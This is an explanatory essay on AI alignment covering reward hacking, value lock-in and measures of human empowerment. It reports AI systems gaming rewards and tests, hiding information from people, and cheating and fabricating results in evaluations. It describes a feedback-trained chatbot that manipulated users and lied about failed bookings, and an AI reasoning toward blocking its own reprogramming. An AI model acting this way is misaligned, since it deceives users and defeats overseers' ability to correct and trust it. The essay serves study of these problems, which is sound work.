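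Suppose a coding assistant's evaluation covers speed but not readability. Both have a true weight of 1, the reward weight for speed is also 1, and λ is 0.5. The assistant's weight is then 1 for speed and 0.5 for readability. If speed and readability each improve with the square root of the effort spent on them, the assistant puts 80% of its effort into speed and 20% into readability, whereas the person would want an even split.

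Wang and Huang prove that, in general, the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered qualities, and the result is worse for the person than the best division of effort. They present their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher should deny, and most are hard to dispute, such as that effort is limited and that agents respond to evaluation.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from finite evaluation alone. That axiom requires only that an evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are qualities. A single score that added speed and readability in the right proportions would satisfy it, and an agent that maximised this score would divide its effort exactly as the person wants. The model rules this out with a separate assumption that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight.

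Wang and Huang consider a single overall score, and object that it loses most of the information about the separate qualities. That is true, but the agent doesn't need this information if the score ranks its options correctly. They prove that leaving something out distorts behaviour. This probably applies to most real evaluations, because nobody knows the right proportions or can measure everything that matters.

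Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse as agents gain more tools, because the tools can interact in many more ways. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero. They conclude that the severity of hacking increases without bound.

The fall in coverage is plausible, but the conclusion relies on distortion always growing as coverage falls, which is unproven. The paper's own model has counterexamples. If the other numbers from the coding example stay the same, but there are ten equally important qualities and the evaluation covers five, the person loses about 5% of the best achievable value. With a hundred qualities and only one covered, the loss falls to about 0.5%. With none covered there is no loss, because the model assumes that an agent with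 no evaluation to follow pursues what the person wants, which is a very generous assumption about a real AI system.

An experiment could settle more than the theoretical model does. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same AI different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation ignores, but they don't report running this test.

### What current systems exploit

Many of the best-documented cases of reward hacking involve rewards that the system did not learn from people, which suggests that the problem is not specific to goal inference.

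*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, a system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It didn't finish the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. In the strategy game StarCraft II, AI agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that recovered over time, so the agents waited for this and then damaged them again. A system playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stayed in the starting town to watch the moving water and flowers.

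None of these systems learned its reward from people. The CoastRunners researchers used the game's own score, while the StarCraft and Pokémon developers wrote the reward themselves. Developers also wrote the objective in two other cases in the collection. In one, a system had to turn aerial photos into maps and then reconstruct the photos from the maps. It learned to hide details of each photo in its map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In the other, an adversary earned reward for widening the gap between two learning agents' scores. It was supposed to set useful challenges, but it appeared to recognise which agent was which, and made the task harder for one and easier for the other.

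By contrast, a simulated robot hand learned its reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Better inference from the same choices wouldn't have solved the problem, because the people were mistaken about what they saw.

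We can't tell from these six accounts how common each kind of hacking is, because Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising. But some of the clearest evidence about current models also involves hacking of fixed tests. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, so the post is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

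METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That rule gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, but counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

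Even apart from the cheating, the higher figure isn't a credible measure of ability. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, too few to measure horizons that long reliably. The gap between the two estimates shows how much a score can depend on whether evaluators notice cheating and how they treat it. However, METR observed the model during a test, so its result doesn't show which training rewards led to the behaviour.

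OpenAI has reported similar behaviour in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document that describes the model's capabilities and risks. R&D World quotes the card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." Fabricated results could deceive a human reader as well as an automatic grader, so this evidence is harder to classify. Marklund and colleagues also mention recent reports of AI agents that modified unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores, and in those cases the target was clearly a fixed test.

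This evidence counts against the idea that reward hacking comes especially from goal inference. But it doesn't show that inferred rewards are safer, because cheating on a fixed test is often easier to detect. An evaluator can check whether an agent has changed a test file, but if an assistant learns to win approval with pleasing but false answers, the people who would have to notice are the ones it has misled. Wang and Huang use this difficulty to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them. If raters can't tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, a reward model trained on their choices will give too much weight to pleasing people.

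Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. In Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the reward could come from unit tests, human ratings, a written set of principles or all three. A designer who uses only unit tests is still guessing that passing them is what people want, and an assistant can exploit the errors in that guess too.

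## How can an AI's objective lock in values?

An AI's objective can match what people want when designers write it and still serve them badly later, because people change their minds. Most writing on value lock-in concerns whole societies, but a formal model of one person and one assistant makes it easier to see why the problem is hard to prevent through design.

### Why values might stop changing

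Values have changed throughout history, partly because nobody could prevent it. In his essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill points out that rulers die, can't determine the next generation's values, and can't set up institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their death. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all three limits.

MacAskill's first mechanism comes from Finnveden and colleagues. Suppose a government with no serious rivals wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to enforce that constitution and gives it control of the police and the army. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single accident destroys them all. The AGIs that do the daily work may drift as they learn, so the government reloads the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the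 ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

A ruler could also stay in power indefinitely as a digital copy of their own mind. Or the makers of new minds could choose what those minds value, so a regime wouldn't need to force its citizens to obey because they would sincerely approve of it. Choosing values this way could lock them in even without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations forming their own views, well-meaning people could end it by passing on the morals of their day too effectively.

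An AI might also lock in values without anyone intending it. Suppose the corridor robot's objective is the number of mornings on which storeroom A is clear over the next ten years, and its owner now plans to reprogram it to clear B. By the robot's current objective, the new program would score thousands of points lower, so a robot that could foresee and block the update would score higher by doing so. The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed objective. The essay *what is lock in* traces this reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose instrumental convergence hypothesis says that an agent with an initial goal will develop certain further goals that follow from it, including keeping the initial goal intact. Bostrom also described a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. If an AI that protected its objective gained that position, nobody could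 correct it.

This argument establishes what would serve a fixed objective, but not whether a particular AI can foresee an update and block it.

MacAskill finds lock-in hard to define. He prefers Finnveden and colleagues' definition, in which lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might end up holding suddenly becomes much narrower. This makes lock-in a matter of degree. Defining it as a state that nobody can escape would exclude cases where leaders could change their society but never do, which he regards as some of the central ones.

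How likely lock-in is remains a matter of judgement. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover, but he doesn't derive that figure from a model. Crooked Timber describes three of his claims as contentious: that society is still relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. One objection is that almost nothing has lasted so far. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that a long period of change can end in stability, but not that societies have stable states to settle into.

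### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem in one person. They adapt the idea of value lock-in from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, and use "reward lock-in" to mean that an AI unnaturally keeps that person at a particular set of preferences while the two interact.

In standard reinforcement learning, a single reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, in which action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's action can change θ as well as the world, so a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of each combination of new world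 state s′ and new cognitive state θ′.

The same person can therefore score the same step differently depending on when someone asks. The model doesn't specify which score should count, so the designers have to decide that when they choose the AI's objective.

The paper's main example is Bob, who has never cared for conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a believer, and if the AI then does nothing, he changes back. Unconverted Bob rates the content −100, and converted Bob rates it 100. Suppose unconverted Bob rates doing nothing 10 and converted Bob rates it −100, as in a mathematically identical example in the same paper.

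One natural objective, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first piece of conspiracy content scores -100, because Bob still judges it by his original preferences. Each later piece scores 100, while leaving him alone scores 10 per step. Over two steps, converting Bob scores 0 in total and leaving him alone scores 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps, converting him scores higher, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the outset.

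The alternative is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. This initial-reward objective protects him if he didn't yet believe in conspiracy theories, because the AI loses 100 points for each piece of conspiracy content it shows him, even if he comes to enjoy it. But if Bob was already a believer when the designers recorded his preferences, the AI earns 100 points for each piece and keeps showing him more. If he later loses interest, the AI draws him back in, because his new wish to be left alone doesn't affect its score.

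### Following preferences or freezing them

If an AI's objective follows a person's preferences as they change, the AI has a reason to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. Designers can remove that reason by fixing the objective to the preferences the person has at one time, but this holds the person to whatever they wanted then. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his values at the start of treatment. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

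Taking a new snapshot every month wouldn't necessarily help, because converted Bob would say each month that he wants to stay as he is, and the AI would have helped to produce that answer.

Freezing the objective fixes the standard by which the AI judges a person's life, but the person's preferences can still change completely. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that serves this initial ambition pushes him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the AI still goes by the old ambition and keeps pushing.

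Carroll and colleagues describe another person, Diana, whose case has exactly the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Many people would side with converted Diana but with unconverted Bob, because Bob's converted self is the product of manipulation. No general formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can give both answers, because those are identical in the two cases.

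A defender of real-time reward might argue that the AI should convert Bob if he gains 100 points at every later step, but this assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob and that points at different times can be added up. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob cannot fix the problem by reporting stronger feelings either. Unconverted Bob could change his score from −100 to −10,000 to outweigh the later gains, but converted Bob could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

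Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves unconverted Bob alone, but planning one step ahead also leads it to show people clickbait, which they click before they lose trust in the recommendations. An AI that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But planning further ahead also makes slow forms of influence possible and gives them more time to increase the AI's reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

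### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges each step.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so the AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
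| Initial reward | The person at the start | Causes reward lock-in, and can make someone like Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
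| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still favours clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide who the person ought to be |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

The last of these is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This allows some influence on the person, as long as every version would accept it. In Bob's case the versions disagree, so the AI does nothing.

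That seems right for Bob, but the same rule leaves Diana on the sofa. The rule also treats action and inaction differently. Unconverted Bob can veto the content, but converted Bob can't veto its absence, even though he scores it at −100. The rule therefore favours whatever would have happened without the AI, and for some systems it's unclear what that would be. A social media feed, for example, has to show something, and whatever it shows will influence people's hobbies or politics.

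Some of these objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender system that counts clicks comes close to maximising real-time reward. When people compare a chatbot's finished answers, they judge after the answers have affected them, which is similar to final reward. A developer who learns a reward model once and then optimises for its score over long conversations is close to using initial reward. Carroll and colleagues say these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

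Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, which is enough to prove that each objective can fail but not to show how often it would. They also assume that the AI already knows every version of the person's reward function. This strengthens their conclusion, since even perfect goal inference wouldn't tell the AI which version to serve. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

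### What happens when language models learn from users

The Bob example implies that an AI will learn to influence people if their later approval counts as success. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models.

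The case closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who already wanted to take drugs or steal. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view their question implied, however extreme. In these last two settings the chatbot confirmed what people wanted more than it changed it, which is closer to entrenchment.

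In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no difference from the original model. When the researchers had a version of this chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

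Their attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler tactics. In a travel-booking task, users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. With filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

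These experiments show that training on feedback can produce manipulation when some users reward it. They don't show how many real people would reward it, because no real users took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up with the undecided users was unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, too short to show whether a changed or strengthened preference would last.

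### When people and models learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that regularly retraining a model on what its users now think can cause lock-in, even though developers could do this to try to prevent it. The model learns people's beliefs, strengthens them by repeating them back with an air of authority, and then learns the strengthened beliefs in its next round of training.

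In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each takes a new, imprecise measurement at every step. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result. The people treat the result as independent evidence, but it already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are 100 people, the AI gives each person's belief 0.2 of the weight they claim for it, and each person discounts the AI's answer by the same factor. If everyone starts equally confident, the AI ends up with 100 × 0.2 = 20 times one person's confidence. Each person then adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 times their original confidence to their own belief. Each round therefore multiplies the old confidence by four. The first few measurements have been through the most rounds, so they soon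 outweigh all the later ones, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the trust on each side is 0.05, the multiplier is only 0.25, so repeated beliefs lose influence and the group finds the truth.

The general condition for lock-in is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each of them and λ₂ is their trust in the AI. With 100 people, lock-in occurs if λ₁ and λ₂ are both just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that millions of users wouldn't automatically meet the condition, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of its users, would also make lock-in less likely. The theorem concerns beliefs about something that has a true answer, so it doesn't directly cover values, where there may be no fact for evidence to reveal.

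Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows what the loop could do under those conditions, but real people may be more stubborn or better informed.

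The evidence from real people is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. For ideas related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site hosting the conversations switched to a newer version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so these sudden turns suggest that the new versions contributed. All six analyses that followed the most active users individually pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

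The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot is also indirect evidence of their beliefs, since someone may ask about fewer political topics because they have found a different use for the new version. The idea of an echo chamber has a longer history in research on recommender systems, which is still divided after many experiments. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

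### When people want lock-in

Some lock-in is deliberate and seems reasonable. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest wish, she can't use it to commit herself to avoiding unhealthy food, which was the point of her first request.

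Societies also bind themselves, as when many constitutions make basic rights harder to change than ordinary laws so that a temporary majority can't take them away. Most people would probably want an AI to refuse to help anyone cancel elections, even though that would lock in a value. The Forethought essay also suggests that rival countries might both prefer a treaty enforced by AGI, because it could spare them the harm of conflict.

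These commitments differ in what they leave open, which matters as much as how firm they are. Rights to vote, speak and leave help people revise their other values, whereas a law that fixes the state religion doesn't. According to MacAskill, the values that persist could include ones that specify how to revise them, so a society could lock in a process for changing its values.

Even then, somebody has to choose the rights, which amounts to picking a privileged reward function for everyone. A permanent list drawn up when most powerful people accepted slavery might well have protected slave owners' property. An expiry date would limit the damage from such a mistake, and MacAskill notes that AGI-enforced treaties needn't last forever. But it would also end the protection for people who still need it.

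## How is a person's range of choices measured?

An assistant built to keep a person's options open needs a numerical measure of those options to maximise. Researchers have proposed several measures, which give different values even for a person choosing between two rooms. Some measure how much the person's actions determine what happens next, and others measure how many possible goals the person could reach.

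### Empowerment as information

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much influence a person's actions have. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the person's actions as the input and the state of the world some steps later as the output. The actions have a lot of influence if an observer who saw only that later state could work out a lot about what the person had done.

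Information theory measures this in bits. The entropy of an outcome is the uncertainty about it, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the state once the observer knows the action.

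Mutual information depends on how the person behaves. If someone always goes to room A, an observer learns nothing new from their actions, however many doors are open. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of behaviour could produce, which engineers call the channel capacity.

Suppose a person can reliably reach any of three rooms. Which room they end up in is most uncertain if they pick each one a third of the time, which gives an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Knowing their action removes all of that uncertainty, so their empowerment is 1.58 bits. With two rooms it would be 1 bit, and with one room it would be 0.

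Now suppose there are two rooms on different floors, and a faulty lift takes the person to the floor they chose 90% of the time and to the other floor 10% of the time. The best pattern is to press each button half the time, which gives the outcome an entropy of 1 bit. But an observer who knows which button the person pressed still has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where they ended up. The person's empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate nearly halves it.

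If the lift went to the wrong floor 90% of the time, their empowerment would still be 0.53 bits, because they could press the other button. By definition, empowerment is the same whether or not they know they could do this.

In the full definition, given in Du and colleagues' paper on assistance, A is a whole sequence of actions and S is the state at the end of it. The person has to commit to the sequence in advance, without reacting to anything on the way, which can understate their control. For example, if one of two doors unlocks at random each morning and a green light shows which, someone who can look at the light gets through every time, but someone who has to plan every step beforehand gets through half the time.

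The sequences also mean that empowerment takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly 10 million possible ten-step plans. An exact method exists for small worlds with known rules, but Du and colleagues note that it doesn't scale to large worlds or long plans.

### Counting and spreading out the results

Counting the states a person could reach takes less computation. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, uses such a count to train one agent to help another without knowing its goal. For a current state s, the paper's simplest measure is the number of states s′ for which P(s′ after n steps | s) is above zero.

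Counting reachable states doesn't require a search for the best pattern of behaviour, but it ignores how reliably the person can reach each state. A lift between two floors that works 90% of the time scores 1 bit on a logarithmic scale, the same as one that always works, because the person could end up on either floor in both cases.

In their grid simulation, Du and colleagues measured the person's range of choices by sampling 1,000 paths and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. This works well on a grid where moves have predictable results, but it fails where positions vary continuously, because almost every path then ends somewhere slightly different.

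For those cases, Du and colleagues replaced the count with a variance. Their program simulates many paths from the current state, picking actions at random (these paths are called random rollouts), and calculates how widely the endpoints spread. This is fast enough to use while a person is controlling a machine.

But a wide spread doesn't always mean many choices. Suppose a person can reach two rooms, at 0 and 10 metres along a corridor. If random paths end in each room equally often, the variance of the end positions is 25. With five rooms, at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 metres, the variance falls to 2, although the person can reach more than twice as many rooms.

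Random disturbances also spread the endpoints, even though the person can't control them. Du and colleagues say their method therefore relies on the noise being similar everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. They compared the variance with the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright. They left a rigorous study of the method to future work. In their grid experiment, this approximation occasionally led the assistant to block the person's goal.

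### Measuring what a person actually does

Empowerment describes the most that a person's actions could reveal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure effective empowerment instead, which is the information that the person's actions carry under their actual behaviour. Their formula is

𝓔 = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)],

where E[·] is the average over what might happen, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is a later one. The delay before s⁺ is random, with longer delays less likely. The discount factor γ (gamma) sets both the typical delay and the weight of later steps. If γ is 0.9, the average delay is about ten steps. Because the formula adds up the information over time, a robot can score well by helping the person reach a place where they will have more influence later.

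This makes estimation easier, because the robot can learn from behaviour it observes without searching through behaviour the person never shows. Myers and colleagues also want the robot to help people reach the states they want, rather than every possible state.

However, a measure based on actual behaviour can give a low score to someone who has several options but usually picks the same one. Suppose both storerooms are open, and a person goes to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Their empowerment is 1 bit, but the information in that choice is only 0.47 bits. If they always go to A, that information is zero. A robot that maximised the behaviour-based measure would gain nothing by keeping B open for someone who had never gone there, even if they might want to one day.

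Myers and colleagues explain their objective geometrically. Each action gives a set of probabilities for future states, which they draw as a point, and the robot tries to spread the points apart. They equate the mutual information with the distance from the average of these points to the furthest one. This is correct for behaviour that maximises the information, but not in general. For the person who goes to B 10% of the time, the distance to the furthest point is 3.32 bits, while their choice carries only 0.47 bits. The geometry therefore fits the 2005 definition better than effective empowerment.

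To estimate effective empowerment, they train neural networks on a matching task. The networks receive a batch of moments and a batch of later states, and have to work out which later state followed which moment. One network has access to the person's action and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates

log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)],

apart from a constant. This is how much more likely the later state is given the person's action than it would be without that information.

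Suppose the person using the faulty lift presses each button half the time. They reach the floor they chose with a probability of 0.9, while an observer who didn't know which button they pressed would give that floor a probability of 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. When the lift goes to the wrong floor, it is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, which again comes to 0.53 bits. The robot receives this log ratio as its reward and learns by trial and error which of its actions increase it.

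The method requires the robot to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation, and to practise with the person, since it can't learn from old recordings alone. It also assumes that the person and the robot have the same view of the world. Myers and colleagues warn that an agent able to restrict its own observations might find a way to hack the reward.

### Finding the decisions in a piece of text

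A person writing computer code has too many possible next steps for any of these counts to be practical. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shortcut for language models that suggest how to continue a program. The model should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

They start with code that someone has already written and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the text after the cut is, and the rule keeps the longest stretch that satisfies

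−log π̂(next i pieces of text | text so far) < η.

Here π̂ is the model's probability for the whole stretch, and η (eta) sets how much uncertainty the rule allows. The assistant learns to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose η is 0.32, which keeps text with total probability above 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running totals are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. The assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η at 4, it would continue until the total fell to about 0.06.

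Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment through an inequality. The information the programmer's next piece of text carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of that text. A predictable next step therefore gives the programmer little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it. The model can't calculate the programmer's true entropy, so the method estimates it from the probability the model assigns to the one continuation the programmer actually wrote. Ellis and colleagues call this a rough approximation.

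The inequality shows that predictable text can't carry much information, but it doesn't show that unpredictable text is important. The method takes little computation because it treats surprise as a sign of an important decision, and that sign is unreliable. Someone might name a counter "i" or "j" with equal probability, which gives the choice an entropy of 1 bit even though the program works the same either way. A programmer may also routinely accept a default setting that decides who can read a file, and the rule would train the assistant to fill it in because it is predictable.

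### Measuring choice by possible goals

Unlike the measures so far, another approach starts with a list of many goals a person might have and calculates how well they could achieve each one.

Turner, Smith and colleagues do this with a measure called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They developed it to study when AI agents would seek power for themselves, but the formula can describe a person's position too:

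POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward of the current state under one reward function, and V*(s) is the highest total reward any agent could get from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next. It then averages over a distribution of reward functions, and the factor in front converts the long-run total into a reward per step.

Suppose the value of being in each room is a random number between 0 and 1, and the person can move to the best room and stay there. With one room open, their POWER is 1/2 on average. With two it is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4, because the highest of a set of random numbers tends to be larger when the set is larger. Each extra room adds less than the one before.

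Unlike empowerment, POWER measures what options are worth. To calculate it, someone has to choose a distribution over reward functions, which serves as a prior over goals. The calculation also requires the best possible behaviour for every reward function, and assumes that the person can find it.

Heitzig and Potham drop that last assumption. In their metric, a goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. For each goal, the robot estimates V, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. This estimate can allow for mistakes, habits and what the person expects others to do. The person's power in bits is then

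W = log₂ Σ V^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals. If the person can achieve any of k goals for certain, W is log₂ k, the same as their empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. If it were 1, four goals with a 50% chance of success each would count as much as two certain ones. Heitzig and Potham set it above 1 so that the robot has a reason to reduce uncertainty. At ζ = 2, the four uncertain goals add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits, while the two certain goals give 1 bit.

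The faulty lift gives the person a 90% chance of reaching whichever floor they choose. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or 0.70 bits, and their empowerment is 0.53 bits. The gap between the two measures changes with the lift's reliability.

| Chance that the lift goes to the chosen floor | Empowerment (bits) | Power with ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
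| 80% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −1.00 |

When the lift goes to the chosen floor 90% of the time, power (W) is higher than empowerment, but below about 76% it is lower. At 50%, the buttons have no effect and the floor is random. Empowerment is then zero, the same as if the lift always went to one floor. Power, however, is −1 bits for the random lift and 0 bits for one that always goes to the same floor. A robot that maximised power would therefore have a reason to make the lift predictable even if the person still couldn't control it.

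The case for ζ = 2 is partly a matter of taste. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham argue that a person whose outcome depends entirely on chance should score as far below zero as a person with complete control scores above it. With k possible outcomes, ζ = 2 gives them scores of −log₂ k and log₂ k. This symmetry doesn't show that people dislike uncertainty as much as ζ = 2 implies.

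The logarithm and the exponent are better justified. Heitzig and Potham list seven conditions for combining a person's chances of achieving different goals. For example, a person's total power across two unrelated situations should be the sum of their power in each, and delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations is better. They prove that, apart from the choice of units, only a formula of this form with ζ above 1 meets all seven conditions.

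The same proof doesn't settle how to measure the chance of achieving a single goal. Several formulas meet their conditions for that measure, and they pick the simplest, a probability that counts for less the longer the goal takes. The 2026 version also requires that the person's current state satisfy at least one goal. If that is a separate goal, it adds 1 to the sum, and the person with the faulty lift has about 1.39 bits before any discount for delay. The numbers can therefore be compared only when they use the same conventions.

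Heitzig and Potham also compare their metric with empowerment for someone who makes one choice with perfect rationality. If ζ is 1 and each outcome is a goal, power is never less than empowerment. For the faulty lift, power is then log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. This ordering can fail at ζ = 2, as the table shows, or if the person makes mistakes.

Mistakes matter most when there are many options. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 values the room they want at 1 and every other room at 0. With two rooms, they pick the right one 88% of the time, and their power at ζ = 2 is 0.63 bits. With six rooms their power is 1.09 bits, but with twenty it falls to 0.65, because they pick the right room only 28% of the time. Heitzig and Potham calculate that power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is roughly six here. The person's empowerment would keep rising, to 4.32 bits with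 twenty rooms, because it doesn't account for their errors.

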